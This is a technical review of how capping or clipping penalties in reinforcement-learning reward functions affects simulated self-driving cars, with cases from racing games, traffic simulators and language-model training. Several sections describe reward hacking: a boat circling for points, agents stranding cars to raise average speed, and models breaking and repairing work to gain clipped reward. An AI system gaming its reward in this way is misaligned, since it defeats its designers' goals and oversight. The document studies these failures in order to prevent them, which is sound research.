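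Because the network takes its reward weights as input, a designer can change how a trained car drives without retraining it. Rowe and colleagues train with collision weights from 0 to 3, then set the weight to 3 when using the trained network, as part of a "careful-driver" setting. *CounterPlay* (2026), which further trains self-play drivers on situations where they failed, measures the effect of changing such settings. Its agent had at-fault collisions in 1.92% of tests under an aggressive reward setting and 1.79% under one halfway between aggressive and normal, with nearly the same overall score. In a separate comparison, a cautious profile led to fewer collisions and off-road events than an aggressive one, but the car completed fewer drives. Both comparisons involve whole driving styles, so they do not show how much of the change came from the collision weight.

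Crash rates measured in self-play also depend on how the other cars drive. Distelzweig and colleagues trained agents with their two reward functions, which penalise a collision at 10 metres per second by 1.5 and 4 points. Both agents had low at-fault collision rates among copies of themselves, but not among cars controlled by a standard rule-based car-following model, even after 100 billion steps of training. The larger penalty came with extra terms for comfort and lane position, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalty size. It does show that an agent can look cautious in self-play because the other cars avoid it.

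### Penalties in a racing game

Racing gives a driver more reasons to take risks, since contact with another car or a shortcut across the grass can gain a place. GT Sophy, a Sony AI agent that has beaten top human players of Gran Turismo, is trained with several penalties to discourage this. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists the penalties but not their sizes. The agent loses a constant amount for any contact with another car. If it is judged to be at fault, it also loses an amount proportional to the square of the difference between the two cars' velocities, so doubling the difference quadruples that amount. It is also penalized for hitting walls and leaving the track, and rewarded for progress and overtaking.

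Ma and colleagues had a language model write new reward functions for the game, including the weights, and improve them over four rounds. They instructed it to aim for winning races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. They then measured how long each final agent spent in contact with other cars and off the course. For each measure, they set the limit at the worst value among five GT Sophy agents. They had added the off-course measure because some agents were taking illegal shortcuts.

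When a person commented on the driving after each round, all ten final agents stayed within the limits, and three had a better average finishing position than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of the ten stayed within the limits.

Every reward function from the version with human comments included a term against collisions and a penalty for leaving the track. Ma and colleagues found that adjusting only the weights could make most of these functions agree almost perfectly with the best one, so the weights seem to account for much of the difference between good and bad reward functions. However, each round could change any part of the reward function, so the results do not show what a larger collision penalty alone would have done.

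### Changing one weight at a time

*Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) comes closer to isolating the trade-off. It trained a simulated car to join a motorway and varied the weight of the penalty on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Each trained policy then drove roughly 19,000 merges. There were no collisions with weights up to 0.00075. Above that, the collision rate rose with the weight, while the ride became smoother.

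The experiment increased the value of smoothness instead of reducing the collision penalty, but both changes make the penalty smaller relative to what the car gains by risking a crash. The sudden start of collisions also fits the break-even formula, in which a risk becomes worthwhile only once the gain is large enough. Zero collisions in 19,000 merges is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about one in 6,300, at the 95% confidence level.

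*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) tested larger collision penalties in a task that involved avoiding pillars, not driving. The researchers raised the penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then 10, kept all other settings the same, and trained ten agents at each new value. In tests at the size used in training, a penalty of 10 reduced the collision rate from 6.5% to 1.0%.

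The benefit was uneven. The researchers wanted the agents to keep enough distance to handle larger sizes than they had trained on, but at a penalty of 10 only three of the ten agents stayed more than 20 millimetres from the pillars. All 30 agents trained with an extra reward term for keeping away from obstacles stayed beyond that distance. A collision penalty applies only on contact, so a near miss incurs no penalty, and a larger penalty gives no direct signal of how much room to leave.

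When every collision carries the same penalty, an absolute cap replaces it with a smaller one, so capping a penalty of 10 at 0.2 produces exactly the reward function with a penalty of 0.2. In this experiment, such a cap would have made collisions six and a half times as frequent. The racing experiment by Afonso and colleagues, which used a different game from Gran Turismo, had a similar result. Cars left the track less often as the off-road weight went from −1 to −50, though not at −100.

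### What a test of the cap would need

None of these driving studies changes only a cap, and a published experiment that does so is hard to find. The nearest equivalent capped a speed penalty on simulated robots, but it measured how long a robot could hold a position and involved no crashes. It is still unclear how simulated drivers respond to caps that penalize mild and severe crashes equally, or to relative caps that depend on the reward already earned, because changing a flat penalty cannot test either.

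A suitable experiment would use a full penalty that depends on crash severity, for example 20 points for a scrape and 1,000 for a fatal crash. Some agents would train with the full penalty, some with absolute caps at several levels and some with a relative cap. The rest of the reward function, the training algorithm and the amount of experience would stay the same. The rule for what happens after a crash would also stay the same, because the Tartu results combine a larger penalty with termination.

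The scenes should contain gaps whose crash risk the designers have set and the car can recognise. The break-even formula then predicts the highest risk an agent should accept. With 6 points still to come and a merge worth 0.5, that is about 4.3% under a cap of 5, 0.9% under a cap of 50 and 0.05% under a penalty of 1,000. At a 0.05% risk, observing 100 crashes would take about 200,000 merges, but a simulator running 300,000 steps a second could complete them in under three minutes at 250 steps each.

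Large penalties can also disrupt learning, and a badly trained agent may crash often for reasons unrelated to its incentives. Rescaling the values that the network predicts, as PopArt does, would reduce this problem for every group. Starting all agents from the same competent driver would also help. The researchers should then score each agent under both the capped and the full reward function. If agents trained with the full penalty earned more capped reward than those trained with the cap, the capped agents would not have found their best strategy, and their crash rate would be weak evidence of the cap's effect.

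Each condition would need perhaps ten training runs, because results can vary widely between random seeds. Every agent should also face the same test traffic, because careful drivers nearby can prevent crashes that a reckless agent would otherwise cause. The GPUDrive agents trained in 24 hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, five conditions with ten runs each would take 50 processor-days.

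## When does a cap prevent reward hacking, and when does it cause it?

Capping an agent's rewards prevents reward hacking when the unwanted behaviour would otherwise earn more than doing the task properly. Capping its penalties may cause reward hacking, because the agent has less reason to avoid the worst outcomes and can sometimes gain reward by doing damage and then repairing it. Most of the evidence comes from outside simulated driving, including a boat-racing game, a traffic-control simulator and the training of language models.

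### Reward capping as a safeguard

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists reward capping as a possible defence against reward hacking. It says that capping the maximum reward may sometimes be enough, because a cap can prevent strategies that have a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. It also describes an agent that finds a bug in the code that calculates its reward and uses it to get an extremely high score.

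Suppose a driving agent earns 10 points for completing a trip. An odd sequence of manoeuvres has a 0.1% chance of corrupting the distance counter, which would give the agent a million points, and otherwise earns nothing. The trick has an expected return of 1,000 points, a hundred times as much as completing the trip. If the designer caps the total at 10, even without knowing about the bug, the trick's expected return falls to 0.01 and completing the trip is far better.

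A cap fails when the unwanted behaviour earns an ordinary amount of reward. In Amodei and colleagues' example, a cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes. This earns as much as cleaning the office would, so any cap that reduces the reward for closing its eyes also reduces the reward for cleaning. A cap would not have stopped the Tartu cars from driving around the end of the stop line either, because this earned them no unusually large reward.

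Amodei and colleagues add that choosing the right cap could be subtle, since the designer might need to limit the total reward instead of the reward at each time step.

### The boat that circled for points

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes training an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which most people would try to finish the race quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than it could have by finishing the course normally.

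Suppose a full race hits 40 targets worth 25 points each, for a total of 1,000 points, while circling earns 1,200. A per-step cap of 25 changes nothing, because no single target exceeds it. The clipping that Mnih and colleagues used for Atari games would also leave circling ahead, because the boat still hits more targets by circling. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) argues that many cases of reward hacking arise because people misjudge how small rewards add up, and gives a similar racing loop as an example. A per-step cap does little to prevent such cases.

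A total cap of 1,000 removes the extra 200 points, but it only makes circling and racing equal. With discounting, the agent prefers whichever reaches 1,000 sooner, which could still be circling. To make racing score higher, the designer could limit the points from targets to 600 and give the other 400 for crossing the finish line, so a boat that stayed in the lagoon could earn at most 600. CaRL's finite total has a similar effect because the agent earns its points by completing the route.

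### Why capping gains and capping losses differ

On the ten-kilometre trip, a total cap of 10 removes the extra 0.5 points for merging. If the rest of the trip is safe, the agent then has no reason to risk a crash by merging, even if the crash penalty is small.

But the cap has to be high enough to reward the whole task. A car that merges reaches the 10-point cap half a kilometre before its destination and earns nothing for driving the rest of the way. With a cap of 4, every car would reach the limit by the fourth kilometre, and any risk of crashing later would make stopping there the better choice.

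Capping gains makes an agent more cautious about gambles, while capping losses makes it less cautious. Suppose a car can earn 10 points for certain or take a gamble that returns 22 points half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected return, at 11 points, but capping rewards at 10 lowers it to 5.

Suppose the car cannot avoid all risk of a collision. Braking in its lane will certainly cause a scrape with a penalty of 10. Swerving avoids a collision half the time and otherwise causes a crash with a penalty of 30. The expected penalties are 10 for braking and 15 for swerving, so braking is better. If the designer caps the penalty for any collision at 5, the expected penalties become 5 for braking and 2.5 for swerving, and the agent swerves. The capped penalty is the same for a scrape and a serious crash, so the agent considers only how likely a collision is.

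The capped return, min(R, c), is a concave function of the return R, so for a given average return, uncertainty can lower its expected value but never raise it. A floor, max(R, −c), is convex, so uncertainty has the opposite effect.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but which starts out believing that a large negative reward, −L, is possible. Once it has repeatedly received high rewards, it avoids novel schemes that might plausibly lead to −L. If the return it predicts falls below a threshold, it hands control to a safe mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average performance approaches that of its best mentor and that, for a broad class of simply described events, the agent's own policy never causes such an event before a mentor has done so.

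The agent becomes so cautious because it can gain much less from a new scheme than it can lose. Suppose it normally earns 0.9 per step, and a new scheme would earn either 1 or −L. Trying the scheme for one step is worthwhile only if the probability of −L is below 0.1/(1 + L), which is about 0.01% for L = 1,000. Clipping the loss at −1 would raise this limit to 5%.

A small penalty in one task can also mislead an agent in another. OpenAI considers a system that infers a reward function for a new task from many similar games. If those games penalize leaving the road only slightly, the system might wrongly conclude that doing so is unimportant in a task where the stakes are higher.

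### Sudden changes in a traffic simulator

A flawed reward function may seem harmless until a more capable agent trains on it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) published an early systematic test of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed reward functions for four tasks, trained agents on them and measured the results with the reward function they treated as true.

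In the traffic control task, a learned policy sets the acceleration of a few automated cars, and the other cars follow a standard model of human driving. On one road, cars join a motorway from a slip road, and on another, four lanes narrow to two and then one. The true reward favours short journeys and little acceleration. The table shows how the results changed as the researchers enlarged the policy's neural network.

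| Flawed reward | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows are closest to a penalty cap, since the designer has made a penalty too small. Two flawed rewards in the other tasks had a similar fault. A larger network reduced the true reward in only one of these four cases. In another, an Atari game with too small a penalty for jerky movement, longer training eventually reduced the true reward. An undersized penalty therefore does not always lead to reward hacking, and a test that varies only one kind of capability can miss reward hacking when it does occur.

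Pan and colleagues measured capability mainly by network size, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. They also varied training time, the accuracy of the agent's observations and the precision of its actions. In the traffic task, they rounded each acceleration to a multiple of a chosen step size. With finer steps, the agents earned about the same flawed reward but less true reward.

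The clearest sudden change came when the reward used average speed instead of journey time. Small networks merged the automated cars onto the motorway, which slowed traffic slightly, while larger networks left them stopped on the slip road. Suppose 20 cars travel along the motorway at 25 metres per second and would all slow to 23 to let one car in. If that car merges and matches their speed, the average over all 21 cars is 23. If it stays stopped on the slip road, it never arrives, but the average is higher, at 23.8.

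Average speed works like an absolute cap here because a car's speed cannot fall below zero. One stranded car lowers the average by at most a twenty-first of its normal speed, however long it waits, while its journey time can grow without limit.

A weak agent's safe driving under a small penalty is therefore poor evidence that the penalty is large enough. An agent that has not learned to use tight gaps may never attempt a risky merge that its reward function makes worthwhile, but a more capable one trained on the same reward function might. Designers would need to repeat their safety tests whenever they enlarge the network or train it for longer, and the sudden changes mean a steady trend in earlier tests offers little reassurance. Greater skill can also make driving safer, as it seems to have done for Gigaflow's agent.

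Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could spot the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They measured how often each detector rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%. The detectors scored 74% to 89% on the two traffic tasks with undersized penalties, but only 53% to 71% when average speed replaced journey time. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

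### When two rewards agree on ordinary drives

The average-speed reward looks reasonable because higher speeds usually mean shorter journeys. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this kind of correlation. The substitute reward must correlate positively with the true reward in the situations encountered under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs if training on the substitute leads to a lower true return than the base policy's.

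The test used the same traffic simulator, and the true reward was the negative of all vehicles' total journey time. The table gives the median over five training runs, in thousands, where higher is better.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed but kept close to the base policy | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

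Training on average speed alone produced a result 25 times worse than the base policy's. Keeping the agent close to the base policy prevented this and achieved 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward. The researchers tried several restriction strengths and reported the best result. A designer who cannot measure the true reward would find it harder to identify the best result.

The restricted agent maximises

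J − λ√χ²

where J is its return under the substitute reward, λ sets the strength of the restriction, and χ² measures how far the agent's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. Suppose the base policy spends 0.1% of its time stopped on a slip road. An agent that spends 0.2% of its time there loses about 0.03λ, while one that spends 10% of its time there loses about 3.1λ. The loss has no upper limit, and grows without bound as the behaviour becomes rarer under the base policy.

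Under this definition, a cap on collision penalties can go undetected. Suppose the base policy sometimes scrapes other cars but never has a fatal crash. The full penalty of 20 for a scrape and the capped penalty of 5 then occur at the same moments, so they correlate perfectly, even though the cap has also cut the penalty for a fatal crash from 1,000 to 5. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward, but only for policies that stay within situations the base policy sometimes encounters, so the guarantee does not cover fatal crashes.

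Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more pessimistic approach by training the agent against the worst reward function that still has the assumed correlation with the substitute reward. That worst-case reward can be arbitrarily low in situations the base policy never encounters, whereas a penalty cap limits how low a penalty can go. Their agents had better worst-case returns than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method in every environment tested.

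*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats staying close to familiar behaviour as a way of constraining an AI system's capabilities, which reduces the harm from a flawed reward but also limits how much value the system can produce. In the traffic task, the restricted agent's total journey time was still about 24% longer than that of the agent trained on the true reward.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead repair the flawed reward. A judge compares drives by an agent trained on that reward with drives by a reference policy and chooses the better one in each pair. A neural network learns from these choices to correct the reward, mainly by lowering it for behaviour that the flawed function overvalued. On benchmarks from Pan and colleagues' study, this needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch, although the judge was simulated. The method can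 only correct bad behaviour that appears in the drives, so it may miss a crash penalty that is too small if the agent is too weak to exploit it.

### Faults that no longer lower the reward

Language-model training uses similar limits. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, trained a model to write small web applications. Another language model checks each application against a list of requirements, and each fault adds a penalty that depends on its severity. If the application runs, its reward is

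R = 0.2 + 0.8(1 − P)

where P is the sum of the penalties, held just below 1. A missing core feature adds 0.35, so the rewards are:

| Missing core features | Sum of penalties | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.05 | just above 0.20 |
| 4 or more | 1.40 or more | just above 0.20 |

The limit on penalties ensures that any application that runs scores higher than one that fails to run, which receives 0.1 or zero. But after the third missing feature, further faults don't lower the reward, just as a second crash doesn't lower a car's total reward once it has reached a floor.

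The training method compares the rewards of eight attempts at the same task, and the model learns from the differences. If every attempt lacks at least three core features, all eight receive the same reward and the model learns nothing, even if one attempt is much closer to success. Jin and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing training tasks partly on whether the model's attempts earned different rewards.

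Their experiments also show that a graded reward can work much better than one that treats all faults alike. Before reinforcement learning, the model passed 26.85% of tests on a benchmark of web applications. Training with a reward of 1 for a faultless application and 0 for anything else raised this only to 27.00%, while training with the graded reward raised it to 33.00%, despite the limit on P. Distinguishing between degrees of failure seems to have helped the model improve before it could produce a faultless application.

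### A loss that the agent can earn back with a profit

Clipping can also reward an agent for undoing its own work. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on tasks such as online shopping and household chores in a text-based simulator. They divided each task into requirements, some of which depended on others, and scored progress from 0 to 1. The reward for each step was the change in that score, clipped to between −0.3 and 0.3.

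Without clipping, the rewards add up to the final progress score, so breaking something and repairing it earns nothing overall. Clipping can make the total differ from that score. Suppose a task has three requirements in a chain, all satisfied, and the agent breaks the first. The other two lose most of their value because they depend on it. The agent then repairs the fault and, in a separate step, satisfies the first requirement again.

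| Step | Progress afterwards | Change | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the first requirement | 0.17 | −0.83 | −0.30 |
| Repair the fault | 0.67 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| Satisfy the requirement again | 1.00 | +0.33 | +0.30 |
| Total | | 0 | +0.30 |

The agent ends where it started but has gained 0.3 points, because clipping reduces one large loss by more than it reduces the two smaller gains.

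A driving reward could have the same flaw. Suppose a car earns 1 point for each metre it moves towards the lane centre and loses 1 for each metre it moves away, with each step's reward clipped to the range from −0.1 to 0.1. If it swerves 0.3 metres away in one step, it loses only 0.1 points. It can then return in three steps of 0.1 metres and gain 0.3 points, so it gains 0.2 points overall by weaving in its lane.

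Chen and colleagues checked whether their models learned to exploit the flaw. In three training runs on household tasks, totaling 57,600 attempts, the models broke and repaired a requirement in only 1.2% to 1.5% of attempts. The share rose from 0.6–0.7% at the start to a peak of 1.6–2.3%, then fell to 1.0–1.6% by the end. Clipping reduced the total reward slightly, by an average of 0.003 to 0.004 points per attempt. In saved examples from several kinds of task, clipping affected 0.4% to 5.2% of steps.

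These models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and were trained for only 150 updates. They also received a separate reward for completing the task, which gave them an incentive to finish instead of repeating a step. Pan and colleagues' results suggest checking again with larger models and longer training.

Clipping can hurt performance even if no agent exploits it. On the shopping task, a small model trained with the limit of 0.3 completed 63.0% of purchases correctly, compared with 67.7% without clipping. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the limit clipping the large changes in progress that occur when the agent opens or abandons a product.

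An earlier experiment removed all penalties, which is equivalent to capping each one at zero. Between the first and second halves of training, the number of steps per attempt that earned a reward for progress rose from 8.6 to 17.3, but the success rate fell from 17% to 14%. With only penalties, the success rate stayed near 3%. Training with both rewards and penalties avoided both failures.

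## What can replace a limit on penalties?

Designers can limit how often a car crashes instead of choosing how many points it loses for a crash. Constrained reinforcement learning does this by adjusting the crash penalty during training until the crash rate meets the limit. Other designers keep a very large penalty but estimate its effects separately from those of ordinary driving. Others take safety decisions away from the learned policy. In the few direct comparisons, constrained agents broke safety rules less often than agents with a fixed penalty, but they still exceeded their limits or got stuck more often.

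### A limit on the crash rate

Constrained learning gives the agent two numbers at each step. The reward covers progress and comfort, while a separate cost covers danger, for example 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Let J_R be the expected return and J_C the expected total cost of a drive. The designer chooses a limit d, and the task becomes

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

If a crash ends the drive and nothing is discounted, J_C is the crash probability per drive, so d = 0.001 allows one crash in 1,000 drives.

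An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy that has a return of 90 and a cost of 12 with one that has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. The first is better under ordinary reinforcement learning, but only the second is acceptable with a cost limit of 8.

The most common solution, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), is the Lagrangian method. It combines the two quantities using a multiplier λ:

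L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

For any given λ, the agent maximises its reward minus λ times its cost, so λ acts as a crash penalty. Training also adjusts λ itself:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it.

Suppose the ten-kilometre trip has one gap after 4 km, with a crash risk that varies uniformly between 0 and 10% from trip to trip. A crash ends the trip. If a merge is worth 0.5 points and the crash penalty λ is 5, the agent merges when the risk is at most 4.3% and crashes on 0.95% of its trips. The designer limits the crash rate to 0.1% and sets η to 1,000. The first update raises λ from 5 to about 13.5, which cuts the crash rate to 0.31%. Later updates raise λ by smaller amounts until it reaches about 29 and the crash rate meets the limit.

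| Reward for merging | Crash penalty | Highest risk accepted | Trips with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Fixed at 5 | 4.3% | 0.95% |
| 0.5 | Multiplier, settles at 29 | 1.4% | 0.10% |
| 1 | Fixed at 29 | 2.8% | 0.39% |
| 1 | Multiplier, settles at 64 | 1.4% | 0.10% |

Doubling the reward for merging nearly quadruples the crash rate under a fixed penalty of 29. Under the constraint, the multiplier rises until the crash rate is back at 0.1%.

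Setting a maximum for the multiplier λ can reintroduce a cap on penalties. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a limit of zero collisions for a group of agents but keeps λ below a maximum, which restricts λ's influence. In the merging example, a maximum of 5 would leave the crash rate at 0.95% however strict the designer's limit was. Without a maximum, a limit of zero would make λ rise forever, because some gaps are always safe enough to be worth taking.

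### What a limit on the average permits

The limit applies to the average over many drives. In the textbook example, an agent could use the first policy on three drives out of seven and the second on the other four. Its average cost would be exactly 8 and its average return 78.6, which is higher than if it always used the second policy. But the cost on the first three drives would be 50% above the limit. Similarly, a crash limit of 0.1% lets a car take a 10% risk on one trip in 100 if the other 99 carry no risk. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* that such limits can still allow violations, especially early in training or in conditions that differ from those in training.

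A cost of 1 for every crash has the same main defect as a flat penalty, because it treats a scrape and a fatal crash alike. The designer can weight the cost by severity or set a separate limit for each kind of crash, such as 1% for scrapes and 0.01% for fatal crashes. Training then finds a separate multiplier for each limit.

Rare crashes are still hard to learn from. Suppose the limit is one crash per million drives, the agent crashes at about that rate, and it updates λ after each batch of 10,000 drives. About 99% of batches contain no crash, so λ slowly falls. A batch with one crash has a measured rate 100 times the limit, so λ jumps. Adjusting λ this way means the designer no longer has to guess the right penalty, but it doesn't reduce the number of crashes the agent needs to learn from.

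Testing the finished car has the same problem. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proves that a system with a small accident probability p per trial has at least a 13.5% chance of completing 1/p trials without an accident. The paper estimates that supporting a claim of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would require repeating the test.

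### Multipliers that overshoot

A policy takes time to respond to a higher multiplier λ. Until it does, its cost stays above the limit and λ keeps rising, often further than necessary. The agent then becomes too cautious, λ falls, and the crashes return. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a large λ also makes training unstable, because the policy's updates grow in proportion to it.

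Some tasks would cause oscillation even without a delay. In Massiani and colleagues' example, the best policy flips from always unsafe to always safe at a penalty of 10. A multiplier would hover around 10 while the agent switched between the two policies. The agent could meet the limit on average even though neither policy did what the designer wanted.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a technique from control engineering to adjust the multiplier. In its tests, the technique shortened the delay and kept costs closer to the limit than standard updates did, with similar rewards.

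Yang and colleagues remove the multiplier altogether. Their task is to follow a planned path without hitting anything. Let H be the worst safety violation at any point in the drive, with zero or below meaning safe, and let E be the total tracking error. The policy minimises

max(H, E − z)

where z is an allowance for tracking error. Suppose H is 0.3 and E is 12. With an allowance of 10, the larger term is 2, so training reduces the tracking error. With an allowance of 12, the larger term is 0.3, so training reduces the safety violation. Neither term has a growing weight, so the updates stay moderate. The method then looks for the smallest allowance that brings the maximum down to zero.

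Because H is taken from the worst moment of the drive rather than averaged over it, safe driving elsewhere cannot make up for a brief violation. Yang and colleagues report that training was more stable than with multipliers. Their experiments included tests that linked a real vehicle to a simulation.

### Predicted risk as a separate cost

An agent can learn about danger without crashing if its cost reflects predicted risk. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) takes this approach with the ethics-aware agent described earlier, whose crash penalties are 10 and 15 points. Those penalties are smaller than the 25 points for arriving, but a separate cost represents much of the safety objective.

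The agent chooses a target speed, a position in the road and a planning time of up to two seconds, and a conventional planner turns these into a path. The software then predicts where other road users will be. If their predicted outlines overlap with the car's, it estimates the collision probability as

exp(−D²/2)

where D is the distance between the two, scaled by the uncertainty of the prediction. The probability is 61% at D = 1 and 14% at D = 2. If the outlines do not overlap, it is zero.

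A second formula estimates harm on a scale from 0 to 1 from the impact speed, the masses and the side of the impact. By this formula, a 1,500 kg car that hits an 80 kg pedestrian side-on at 10 metres per second causes a harm of about 0.07 to the pedestrian and 0.02 to the car's occupants. At 20 metres per second, the pedestrian's figure rises to 0.30. Risk is probability times harm, and the risk of a planned path is the highest value along it.

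The cost adds three terms with equal weights: the average risk across all road users, the average difference in risk between them, and the worst possible harm regardless of its probability. The third term makes a severe crash count even when it is so unlikely that it barely changes the average risk. Li and Okhrin also trained a "selfish" version whose cost includes only the risk to the car itself.

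They trained the agents in MetaDrive on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes and tested them on 75 others. The full agent's network has a memory of recent steps. The agent also replays surprising experiences more often, because the cost is close to zero most of the time and it would otherwise see few dangerous moments. The table gives the average risk for agents with the three-part cost and for one with no cost. Where a limit applies, it is the strictest one, 0.6.

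| Training | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Cost subtracted from the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Cost limit, without memory | 0.213 | 0.046 |
| Cost limit, without prioritised replay | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| Cost limit, full agent | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The full agent posed less than half as much risk to others as an agent trained with the cost subtracted from its reward. But the two simpler constrained agents did no better than that agent, so the constraint alone does not explain the improvement. The constraint seems to help only when the agent can learn the cost well. With a looser limit of 1.0, only the full agent learned to stay within it during training.

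Including predicted risk accounted for most of the reduction in risk to others, cutting it from 0.398 to 0.158 without any constraint. Even the selfish version of the full agent reduced it to 0.099, because a car that avoids its own collisions also protects others.

In one test scene, the car followed a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic. The full agent stayed behind, while the reward-only agent overtook with little room to spare. The study reports predicted risk but no overall collision rates. It also uses the same risk formula to train and test the agents, so any errors in the formula would affect both training and testing.

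### Fixed penalties and multipliers in the same tests

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods at a simulated junction without traffic lights. The reward function gives 50 points for arriving and subtracts 50 for a collision, so its indifference point is 50%, counting only those terms. The table shows percentages of drives. A violation is a collision or a broken traffic rule, and the last column comes from a harder test with left turns across denser traffic.

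| Method | Arrived | Got stuck | Violation | Violation, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 75.4 | 3.5 | 21.1 | 35.3 |
| Multiplier | 74.5 | 13.1 | 12.4 | 23.1 |
| Backup policy when risk is high | 43.0 | 42.0 | 15.0 | 15.8 |
| Filter with a simplified safety model | 77.3 | 0.2 | 22.5 | 36.1 |
| The researchers' method, RUDC-T | 92.3 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 7.9 |

In the standard test, the multiplier reduced violations by about 40% but did not increase the number of successful drives, as cars got stuck more often instead. A stationary car meets any limit on crashes, so a constraint can produce the same excessive caution as a large fixed penalty. In the denser traffic, the constrained agent arrived on 67.8% of drives, compared with 61.3% for the fixed-penalty agent, but its violation rate was almost twice as high as in the standard test. The multiplier only changes during training,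 so it cannot hold the rate steady when traffic conditions change afterwards.

RUDC-T trains the car to maximise its average return over the worst 25% of outcomes. For a merge with a small crash risk, this gives each crash four times its usual weight. On the ten-kilometre trip, with 6 km left and a penalty of 5, the break-even risk falls from 4.3% to about 1.1%. The agent becomes more cautious, but this offsets only a small part of the effect of capping a penalty of 1,000 at 5. RUDC-T also has a safety filter, so its low violation rate does not come from the new objective alone. The same approach to predicting the full range of returns, without the worst-case emphasis or the filter, had violations on 14.6% of drives.

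Gao, Singh and colleagues (*CRLLK*, 2025) used multipliers to train a lane-keeping agent in Duckietown, a platform for small robot cars. They compared it with agents trained on a fixed reward, using 100 test drives and two random seeds.

| Agent | Collision cost per drive | Distance reward |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete actions, fixed reward | 0.38 | 46.6 |
| Discrete actions, multipliers | 0.17 | 69.0 |
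| Continuous actions, fixed reward | 0.34 | 51.3 |
| Continuous actions, multipliers | 0.05 | 62.4 |

Here the constrained agents were safer and covered ground faster, although the distances for the continuous agents varied widely. Neither constrained agent met the collision limit of 0.02. The better one's collision rate was 2.5 times the limit and the other's was 8.5 times, so a designer has to measure the final rate rather than assume that training has met the limit.

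*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a multiplier to rules written in temporal logic, a formal language that can express the order in which events must happen. Its safest driving agent had a collision rate of 0.143, which was 45% lower than with standard PPO. These studies use different tasks and define collisions differently, so their figures are more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

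### Separate estimates for danger and progress

A designer who wants to keep a large fixed penalty can make it easier to learn by splitting the value estimate. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Cai and Hsu, 2021) uses a reward function that subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision, where v is the car's speed in metres per second. The strictest reward function that Knox and colleagues audited uses the same formula. At the car's top speed of 6 metres per second, a collision loses 36,500 points. Standing still loses 4 points per step, or 12 per second, so without discounting, a crash at top speed loses as many points as standing still for about 51 minutes.

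A single network output would have to represent both scales. An error of 1% of the largest penalty is 365 points, as much as the car loses by standing still for half a minute. An error that large could hide any difference between an efficient drive and a slow one. Rescaling with PopArt keeps training stable, but one estimate still has to cover both scales.

Cai and Hsu therefore write the value of a situation as

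V = V_s + V_c

where V_s covers speed and smoothness and V_c covers collisions. A planner simulates possible futures and chooses the action with the best total value, so collisions keep their full weight in every decision. It then calculates the two parts separately for the chosen action, and the network learns to predict each one. For each part, the network first predicts whether the value is zero and then how large it is. On a clear road, it only has to recognise that V_c is zero, and the large penalties no longer blur its estimate of V_s.

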